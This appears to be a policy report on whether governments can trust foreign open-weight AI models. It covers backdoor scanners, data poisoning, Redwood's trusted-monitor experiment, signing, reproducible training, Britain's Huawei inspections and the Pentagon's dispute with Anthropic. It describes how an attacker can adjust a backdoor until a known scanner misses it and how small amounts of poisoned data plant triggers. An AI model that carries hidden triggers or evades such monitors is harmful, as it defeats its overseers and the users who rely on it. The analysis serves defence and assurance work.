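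Developers with full access to their own models remain cautious about such tools. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, announced a shift in focus from explaining models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models now do more of their reasoning without showing it in their written output, which makes methods that inspect internal activity more urgent. Anthropic already uses monitors that work by translating this activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A ministry examining a foreign model would usually know less about it than Anthropic knows about its own.

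Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that these tools can demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but warns that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). An investigator who finds a working trigger can show it to anyone, but one who finds nothing may have examined a clean model or missed a trigger.

### How far a clean scan should change anyone's mind

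The more often a scanner catches real backdoors, the more a clean scan reduces a user's doubt. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 models (5 percent) contain a backdoor. The scanner wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,500 clean models, so 9,025 of them pass.

If the scanner catches 80 percent of backdoors, 9,125 models pass and 100 of them have a backdoor, so the chance that a model is backdoored falls from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent after a clean scan. If the scanner catches only 10 percent, it misses 450 backdoored models and the chance falls only to about 4.7 percent, so the scan removes almost no doubt. A scanner that caught 5 percent of backdoors, the same as its false-alarm rate, would provide no information.

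The result also depends on what the user believed before the scan, as the same calculation shows for other starting points.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a clean scan that catches 80% of backdoors | After a clean scan that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 19.1% |

Two officials who begin at 1 percent and 20 percent will therefore still disagree after a good scan. The starting figure has to come from judgements about the developer, its government and the difficulty of the attack, not from the test. No public data would let anyone calculate that figure for a Chinese developer. Whether 1 percent is low enough depends on what the model will control.

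An alarm is also inconclusive. In the invented example, the better scanner flags 400 backdoored models and 475 clean ones, so a flagged model has a 46 percent chance of containing a backdoor. With the weaker scanner, the chance is under 10 percent. Investigators should treat an alarm as a reason to look for the trigger. Finding one that works would be far stronger evidence than the scanner's score.

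The higher detection rate is plausible for a derivative uploaded by a stranger who used a published attack, since researchers build scanners to catch such attacks. With a capable state, the realistic worry is a detection rate of 10 percent. A developer that knows which scanner a ministry uses can run it on its own model before release and adjust the backdoor until the scanner no longer detects it. GRASP shows that attackers can train a model to evade a specific detection method. The 10 percent figure is only a guess, because nobody has measured how published scanners perform against a state that prepares for them. A ministry could keep its scanner secret, but then outside researchers could not check its error rates.

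Using several scanners helps if they fail on different models. If a second scanner also caught 80 percent of backdoors and its errors were unrelated to the first scanner's, the 5 percent chance of a backdoor would fall to about 0.2 percent for a model that passed both. TrojAI's organisers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining one team's detectors, though the gains from combining detectors were less consistent on models they had held back. Detectors that rely on the same clue tend to miss the same backdoors. A developer who has prepared for one published scanner can also prepare for a second.

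## Which assurance practices could make a foreign model acceptable?

Scanners leave too much doubt for a high-assurance user to trust a foreign model with important work. Additional practices can limit the damage a bad model could do, which makes it less important to know whether it contains a backdoor, or provide better evidence of how the developer made it. Many organisations already use the cheaper practices, but those that could show how a model was trained are rare, and no developer of a leading Chinese model has offered them.

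### Isolation, permissions and independent checks

Intelligence agencies already run models on isolated networks. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for American agencies on a cloud with no connection to the internet. Isolation largely protects against leaks and lost access, but not against sabotage. It also slows updates, because staff have to bring in each new version by hand and decide whether to trust it.

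Limiting a model's permissions helps against sabotage. The grid operator could let its log model read copies of the fault reports and write to a single folder, but not send email, run programs or alter the originals. The worst a backdoor could then do is produce a misleading summary. Most large organisations already restrict ordinary software this way. The restrictions barely reduce the usefulness of a summarising tool, but they matter more for an agent, which is useful largely because it can act.

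The operator can also check the summaries without relying on the model. A short conventional program could search the original reports for the most serious alarm codes and flag any that the summary leaves out. Engineers could also read a random sample of the summaries. If they check 5 percent, they have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 60 sabotaged summaries, but only a 5 percent chance of catching a single one. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a model that misbehaves only once, in a crisis.

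A second model can check far more output than people can. In 2023 Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide backdoors in some of them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that the researchers trusted, rated how suspicious each program was, and people then reviewed only the most suspicious ones. This caught many more backdoors than reviewing programs at random.

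A ministry could use a weaker domestic model to check a stronger foreign one in the same way. The checker must have a separate origin, since an assistant derived from Qwen would be a poor check on Qwen. The weaker model may miss flaws that are too subtle for it. Checking does not prevent leaks or secure supply.

### Signatures and hashes

A hash, a secure kind of checksum, shows that nobody has altered a file, and a digital signature shows who published it. Together they protect users against anyone who swaps or alters a model after its release.

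In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed why signed model releases matter. It edited an open model, GPT-J, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, GPT-J's developer. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. If EleutherAI had signed its releases, a user who checked the signature would have noticed that the altered model wasn't EleutherAI's.

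Signing a model costs little, and some companies do it routinely. Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025. But a signature has to cover everything the user loads. In July 2025 the company Pillar Security disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file with 1.5 million copies in circulation, according to Fedasiuk. Hugging Face declined to treat this as a security issue.

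A signature, like a checksum, gives no protection against a developer that the user distrusts.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a suggested list of about 50 entries for an AI bill of materials, in seven groups. Germany's and Italy's cybersecurity agencies led the work, so this is also the current German guidance.

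The list covers a hash of the model's weights and the names of its producers, which can include companies that did only some of the later training. It also covers the model's lineage, including any earlier model that the developer trained further or distilled. For each dataset, it includes a hash, the sources, the collection method and, for synthetic data, the generation method.

The lineage entry would help most with derivatives. If Cursor had supplied such a list with Composer 2, buyers would have learned that the model derived from Kimi K2.5 without searching for traces of it. If somebody later found a backdoor in Kimi, an operator with lists for all its software could quickly find every affected product. The operator could also use the lists to find products that depended on a developer that had cut off supply. A list does not make a model safer by itself, and the working group acknowledges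 that users also need security tools to act on the information.

The lists can also have large gaps. The entries are voluntary, the author need not be the model's developer, and an author without access to the weights can enter their hash as "unknown". An American firm selling a Qwen derivative could honestly describe the model's lineage and still have almost nothing to write about the data Alibaba used to train Qwen. The author's signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is true.

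*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that the G7 list is too loose to serve as a minimum. Some entries, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in differently. Friedman and Leiserson would prefer a smaller set of facts that companies can supply now. Use of such lists is still at an early stage. Several security companies sell tools that produce them, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to make them internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements.

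American guidance has since moved in the same direction. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued on 29 July with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, replaces an American list of minimum elements from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) explains that the new version also covers AI software, and that organisations buying software should request an SBOM. A ministry can therefore ask for a standard document, though a developer can still refuse to provide it.

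### Further training by a trusted party

Two American companies have tried to fix DeepSeek-R1 by training it further. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version meant to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on answers to some 40,000 questions about them. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 answered such questions without losing its ability in mathematics and reasoning.

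Microsoft followed in April with MAI-DS-R1, using about 350,000 examples on topics where people had reported bias and another 110,000 intended to make the model safer. Microsoft reported that the model answered 99.3 percent of questions on previously blocked topics and produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776.

Both companies worked on faults they could name and test for. Neither project was designed to remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and neither company could have shown that it had removed one. Zhan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a backdoor could survive such training, especially if the attacker had built it to last.

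Even the censorship may not be completely gone. In 2025 Can Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, using a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. The full-precision model showed little censorship. But when they stored its weights with fewer digits, a common way to save memory, it again gave some answers in line with Chinese government positions. The further training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. A user who compresses a reworked model should therefore test the compressed copy too.

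Further training by a trusted party costs little compared with making a new model, and it can fix political bias or weak refusals. If that party also hosts the model, the user's data need not go to China. But further training does not reliably remove sabotage. Huang and colleagues' method, which installs a known backdoor and then trains it away, is more promising, but they tested it on only one small model.

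### Releasing everything needed to repeat the training

A developer can offer much stronger evidence by publishing the training data and code along with the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, does this with its Olmo models. It also publishes intermediate copies of the weights and a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus with similar openness in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion word fragments, which makes it one of the largest models with such a complete record.

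Repeating the training is expensive, but a government could afford it. The Allen Institute took about 56 days to train its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 1,024 Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $2.75 million. The larger Apertus model needed about 6 million chip-hours, or $12 million at the same price. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, and the leading commercial models take far more computing to train.

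Full release helps with loss of supply as well as sabotage. If the Swiss team stopped work, another country could retrain Apertus, correct its faults and build a successor. It could adapt Qwen's weights but could not remove a suspicious document from the training data and retrain the model.

However, a repeat run rarely produces exactly the same weights. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding in the last digits, and these small differences grow over a long run, so a mismatch is not evidence of cheating. An auditor can instead test whether the two models behave alike, but testing is poor at revealing a rare trigger.

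### Proof that weights came from given data

In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford tested a way to make the match exact. The trainer calculated with extra digits, rounded the results, and recorded which way it had rounded in close cases. An auditor who followed this record on a different type of chip got identical weights. The method worked for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, about 600 times smaller than Apertus, but the auditor still had to repeat the whole training run.

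Spot checks take less computation than repeating the whole training run. The trainer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor repeats the training between a few randomly chosen copies and the ones that follow them. If the auditor repeats 100 of 10,000 such stretches, the check takes 1 percent of the original computation. It would almost certainly catch a trainer who cheated throughout, but 99 percent of the time it would miss poisoned examples added in a single stretch, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

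With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, so an auditor could verify the calculation without repeating it. Kaizen, a system published by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, did this for the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The auditor could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for every training step. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the models ministries want are thousands of times larger.

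Special hardware is the most practical way to verify large training runs. Some processors can encrypt a job while it runs and sign a record of the program and data used and the weights produced. This slows training far less than a cryptographic proof does. Public demonstrations have been modest and have mostly involved further training of an existing model.

The user then has to trust the maker of the processor, usually an American company, and whoever has physical control of the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers, and showed that they could forge such signed records, including for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required physical access, which a foreign developer has to its own servers, so a signed record offers little protection against forgery by the developer. The record would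 be more convincing if the training took place in a data centre that both sides trusted.

None of these methods helps if the training data itself is poisoned. Even a perfect proof that the weights came from a certain dataset would not show that the dataset is free of malicious documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model. If the average document has 1,000 word fragments, Apertus learned from about 15 billion documents, and someone reading one document per second would need around 475 years to read them all. Software can search for known phrases or strange text, but it may miss a document written to look ordinary.

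Publishing the data still gives defenders a great advantage once they suspect a backdoor. They can search the data for a candidate trigger, find who wrote the documents containing it, and retrain without them. An auditor should also make sure the developer did not choose the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can use those numbers to hide a backdoor even when the data is clean.

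### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The best real-world test of assurance by inspection comes from telecommunications. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Britain's experience is more useful because its government tried for a decade to make the equipment acceptable by examining it.

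The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later directed their work. A board set up in 2014 oversaw HCSEC. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Ernst & Young auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

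The HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board could provide "only limited assurance", partly because the centre could not show that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks.

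Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other software converts it into the program that a machine runs. An inspector can confirm that the source code matches the program a company shipped by converting the code and checking that the result is identical. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. When Huawei supplied the full code in 2017, every new package contained more than before, which meant the centre had spent years inspecting incomplete code.

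Huawei's own process was also unreliable, since its engineers could not consistently produce the same program from the same source code. By mid-2018, after much work on both sides, they could do so for one product, in a version that no British operator had yet installed. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records success with eight product versions, but each match still required a special project rather than resulting from Huawei's normal process.

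In 2019 about 40 staff completed 42 product evaluations and four studies of larger parts of operators' networks. The inspections found critical flaws in broadband equipment, which forced operators to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei's repair included a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, which many different attackers could exploit, and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

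In January 2020, despite having only limited assurance about Huawei, the UK government allowed the company into the 5G network but kept it out of the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. The government's experts thought that inspection combined with these limits could manage the risk.

American sanctions changed that in May 2020. They cut Huawei off from chips designed or made with American technology. They also threatened to stop Huawei from sending products to HCSEC for inspection, because HCSEC belonged to a sanctioned company. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar chips or build new tools, and thought that gaining confidence in the result would be "extremely challenging", and perhaps impossible.

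On 14 July the UK government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered all Huawei equipment to be removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, gives the sanctions and the NCSC's advice as the reasons. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, expected the decision to delay Britain's 5G network by up to two years and cost up to £2 billion, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

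Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, instead describes the ban as giving in to pressure from Washington and from the governing party's own MPs. This is probably partly right. The NCSC's published analysis gives good reasons not to buy redesigned equipment, but much weaker reasons to remove older 5G equipment, which the NCSC was still willing to oversee. The NCSC also warned that stripping Huawei out of all British networks would be far riskier than leaving existing equipment in place, and it allowed further purchases for fibre broadband because there was only one other established supplier.

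Inspection continued after the decision. HCSEC moved into a separate company in November 2020 to escape the sanctions. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) noted good progress on individual faults but no overall improvement in quality. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) reports that 35 operators received legal orders in October 2022 that made the 2027 deadline binding. The public has learned little about the inspections since then. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that ministers stopped publishing the board's findings after 2021, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since closed the board.

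Nobody has published evidence that HCSEC found a backdoor. The government's stated reason for the ban was that inspection would no longer provide enough confidence in new products. This loss of confidence resulted from an ally's sanctions, which neither Huawei nor the inspectors could control.

### Whether weights are easier to inspect than Huawei's code

Open weights would remove some of HCSEC's worst problems. A laboratory can compare two hashes to confirm in minutes that the file it examines is the file the operator runs. HCSEC spent most of a decade trying to establish the same thing for a handful of products. A laboratory can also download the weights without the developer's help, so the developer cannot hold back part of the file or delay delivery. Sanctions on the developer would not stop the laboratory from studying a copy it already had.

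Countries could also share the work of evaluating a model. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and HCSEC had no evidence that other countries used the same software. By contrast, everyone who downloads a particular release of Qwen gets the same weights, so a German laboratory's findings would apply directly to a Dutch grid operator using that release.

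Understanding the file is much harder. HCSEC's staff could read a badly written function, work out how an attacker might exploit it and tell Huawei to rewrite it. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. People can read the training data and code, but Alibaba keeps these largely private. A laboratory that obtained them would still have to check that they produced the released weights. This is Huawei's matching problem on a larger scale, because the check requires a full training run, which may not reproduce the weights exactly.

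The developer also has less reason to cooperate than Huawei did. Huawei accepted the centre, answered its questions and fixed the flaws the centre found because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. Alibaba earns nothing when a ministry downloads Qwen for free. A large government buyer might persuade a developer to admit inspectors by offering a paid contract, but I know of no evidence that one has.

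HCSEC's record should also lower expectations because its staff found many careless mistakes, but these were not designed to escape detection. Ten years of inspection by cleared experts with access to source code produced limited assurance, and a ministry starting to examine Qwen would have less to work with.

### Evaluation before each update

Evidence about a model applies only to the version examined. HCSEC aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, while Chinese developers release new models every few months. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 the month after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2.

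An operator using downloaded weights can keep the version that a laboratory has examined, run the same tests on the next one and investigate any unexplained differences before switching. This should catch new faults, such as a rise in insecure code written for one customer, but it won't reveal a backdoor present in both versions. In the meantime, the operator has to run an older model, perhaps with known weaknesses.

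The supplier of a hosted service can change the model at any time. Evaluating the model beforehand is of little use unless the contract fixes the version and requires notice of changes. Even then, the user has no hash to confirm that the model is the one they evaluated. Under GSA's clause, contractors have seven days to report changes that weaken a model's safeguards, so an agency could use the changed model for a week before finding out.

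Public laboratories do not yet evaluate every release for high-assurance users. Fedasiuk suggests that NIST could offer a certificate for model weights, like the safety marks on electrical goods. The certificate would need to list the hash of the weights, the tests and the intended use. It would lapse as soon as anyone trained the model further, because even a little training changes the file.

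## What does refusal cost, and are the alternatives better assured?

Some high-assurance users lose almost nothing by refusing Chinese models. A ministry that can use a leading American service pays more for each request but gets a better model. A ministry that has to run a model on its own computers loses more, because the strongest models it could download are Chinese.

### Price and performance

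The House committees' joint report of 20 November 2026 examines three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor). They used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley. The House Homeland Security Committee says companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the leading models. It finds that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

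None of the three companies is a high-assurance user, and the committees found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that utilities as well as companies will ignore security to save money up front. His prediction is plausible, but a delivery company's choices are weak evidence of what a grid operator would do.

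The saving depends on how much text the user processes. In early 2026 Moonshot charged about $0.60 per million word fragments of input and $3 per million of output for Kimi K2.5. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose the grid operator condenses 1,000 fault reports a day, each 2,000 fragments long, into 200-fragment summaries. It would pay about $660 a year for Kimi and $5,500 for Claude. Saving $4,800 a year is a poor reason to accept any extra risk to a power grid. A company with Airbnb's 250,000 cases a day, each with 4,000 fragments of input and 300 of output, would pay roughly $300,000 a year for Kimi and $2.5 million for Claude, so the saving might reasonably affect its choice.

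These prices are for hosted services. A ministry worried about leaks would run the model on its own hardware and pay for chips, electricity and staff. Those costs depend on the model's size and design, not its country of origin, so choosing Kimi over a similar American open-weight model would save little or nothing.

Chinese developers may not keep their prices this low. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that they are making heavy losses while state investment funds and subsidised computing support them. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A price rise would not affect weights that users had already downloaded, but it could make the next version much less attractive.

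CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the leading American models in performance, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight. That lag barely matters for summarising fault reports, which models have done well for some time. It matters more for difficult programming, as GLM-5.2's low score on CAISI's private test suggests.

The committees argue that nobody can still assume a six-month lag in hacking ability. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is only slightly less than six, so the example suggests that the lag is narrowing but still exists.

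### Users who need the weights

A submarine crew cannot send questions to a distant data centre, and a forward base may lose its connection if an enemy jams it. With open weights, these users can install a model on the hardware they have. They can also train it on classified records without showing them to a supplier, and keep the same version for as long as they like.

Classified work does not always require open weights. Companies can install closed models on isolated government clouds, and *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude has run on classified American networks. An analyst in Washington can therefore use a closed model, but a submarine crew may not be able to. Open weights are also more useful to an allied government than to the American one, because the United States could interrupt an ally's access to American services.

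Such users have alternatives to Chinese weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, can run on a single data-centre chip. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and much of their training data. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of its 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model available in June 2026, which would put it ahead of the versions of these models available then. The ranking changes every few months, so a buyer should compare current versions.

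The buyer should also compare the models on its own work. The grid operator could have Nemotron and GLM-5.2 summarise a few hundred old fault reports on an isolated test machine, then have engineers mark the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. If the engineers see little difference, the operator loses very little by refusing the Chinese model. For an agent that has to repair complex software without help, the difference might be large enough to matter.

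Restrictions on how staff use a model can slow their work more than choosing a slightly weaker model would. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official who described doing in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, which offered no API, no way to build agents and no connection to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but few users would work twelve times faster with a model that was six months newer.

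The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says users may be forced to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees want to reduce the cost of refusal by building an American open-weight alternative, one of their 12 recommendations. But the forced choice describes a start-up's position better than the Pentagon's, because the Pentagon can afford the American models and persuade developers to install them on its own networks.

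### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats delay as the greater danger. It argues that AI will change warfare, that rivals are adopting it too, and that the military that learns fastest by using it will have the advantage. The strategy tells the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It also sets up a team to clear obstacles, which can waive requirements that are not in statute.

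This argument has considerable merit. An army that waits for proof that a model is safe will wait indefinitely, because nobody can supply that proof. Using a model for low-risk work also reveals ordinary faults that laboratory tests miss.

Speed favours a foreign model only when no domestic model can do the job on the available hardware, which is probably rare for the US and more common for a small country. An engineer can download a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 and run it the same day, while a contract with an American developer may take months. But the Pentagon can get most of the same speed by agreeing contracts with several American suppliers in advance, and it added both ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil in 2026. The newest and strongest models are also American, so a policy of using the best model quickly does not favour a Chinese one.

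### The cost of removing a model later

A user who adopts a foreign model quickly may have to remove it later. The House Homeland Security Committee makes this point by comparing foreign models with Huawei and ZTE equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace it, which was far too little, and added about $3 billion at the end of 2024.

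According to Smalley, the committees warn that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost billions. The comparison probably overstates the cost. Carriers had to buy new radios and send crews up towers to install them. A company replacing a model can usually keep its computers, run the old and new models side by side, and switch when the new one works well enough. Most of the expense comes from rewriting instructions, repeating any extra training and testing everything that depends on the model. DoorDash's estimate of six months for one model is a better guide to the scale.

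But a model can be much harder to find than a radio on a tower, because engineers can copy the model, rename it and build it into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee itself makes this point, which is the strongest part of the comparison.

The Pentagon's removal of an American model is a closer parallel. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned Claude on 27 February 2026, the department had to remove it from systems that relied on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. On that schedule, the removal would take about seven months, in a department with a large budget and several willing replacement suppliers.

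Michael also said that depending on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He reported that users preferred the replacements, but he had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success.

Tracing Claude through contractors' software was difficult. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software companies often build on one another's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. A free copy of Qwen on a contractor's own computer may be even harder to trace, because it may leave no invoices or network traffic. Investigators can look for both with Claude, because companies pay for it and run it on servers that Anthropic or its partners control.

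Before adopting a model, an operator can plan ahead to make it easier to remove. It can list every product that contains the model, avoid building other systems around the model's quirks, and regularly test a replacement on real work. These steps would help just as much if a domestic supplier withdrew its model or went out of business.

### Whether domestic models are better assured

Nobody can fully verify the weights of an American or French model either, and outsiders can poison its training data too. The difference is the developer's situation.

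Any government has the kind of legal power over its own developers that France has over Mistral, and it can prosecute anyone who sabotages a model. But the threat of prosecution deters only people who think they might be caught, and a well-hidden backdoor might never be found.

Access to the developer can improve the examination, since it can include the kind of training data that the successful teams had in Anthropic's 2025 exercise. A ministry could ask for this access in a contract with a domestic developer, but Alibaba has no obligation to give it to a foreign ministry.

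Being able to ask for records helps a ministry only if it asks. If it doesn't, a closed domestic model may even be less well examined than Qwen, because any laboratory can study Qwen's weights. A domestic open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data, such as Olmo, has a much stronger claim to be better assured than either.

Motive probably matters most. China's intelligence services want information from American defence agencies and can pressure Chinese developers to help. An American developer would be selling to its own government, and a proven act of sabotage would probably ruin the company. An official can therefore reasonably start by assuming that a backdoor is less likely in an American model. The estimated chance should not be zero, since a disloyal employee or a hacker could still tamper with the weights, and the company's owners might have other aims.

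These advantages all depend on the user's country. An American model is domestic for the Pentagon but foreign for the French army, which has no legal power over OpenAI. The advantages also mostly concern sabotage, and a domestic developer can still refuse to supply what its government wants, as the Pentagon found in early 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the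 wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. Its formal letters to Anthropic were dated 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first applied to an American company.

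The Pentagon relied on two laws. One, the 2018 supply-chain act behind the DeepSeek order, also lets an agency head exclude a supplier from the agency's own purchases without going through the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The other gives the Pentagon separate power over suppliers to national security systems. Because different courts hear challenges under the two laws, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

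Each side had a reasonable concern. A military that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work, and does not want a supplier deciding which lawful missions to support. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the government's business but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic had agreed terms with a customer and did not want to drop two limits on uses it considered dangerous. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The lawsuits were largely about whether it could also stop other companies from using Claude in their defence work.

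The deadline for removing Claude moved several times. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. In a memo of 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, moved the deadline to 2 September and applied it to contractors' defence work as well. She told officials to start with systems for critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. The memo also allowed for exemptions beyond the deadline, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026).

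On 2 April Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The one important difference Breaking Defense found was that the new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Its research laboratory then told contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

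The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". The ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A week later, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a designated risk, because the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

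The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

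On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Seventeen former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request. They called the security rationale a pretext because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before preparing any formal justification.

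In late November the full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act therefore remained in force going into December, so the Pentagon could keep barring Claude from defence work, though contractors could still use it for civilian customers.

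### What "supply-chain risk" measures

The appeals court accepted that a "supply-chain risk" can come from a domestic supplier that openly disagrees with its customer about what the product should do. This is broader than what most people would probably take the term to mean, which is that an enemy might use a product for spying or sabotage. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling for this. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and that Congress's own words point to a different set of threats.

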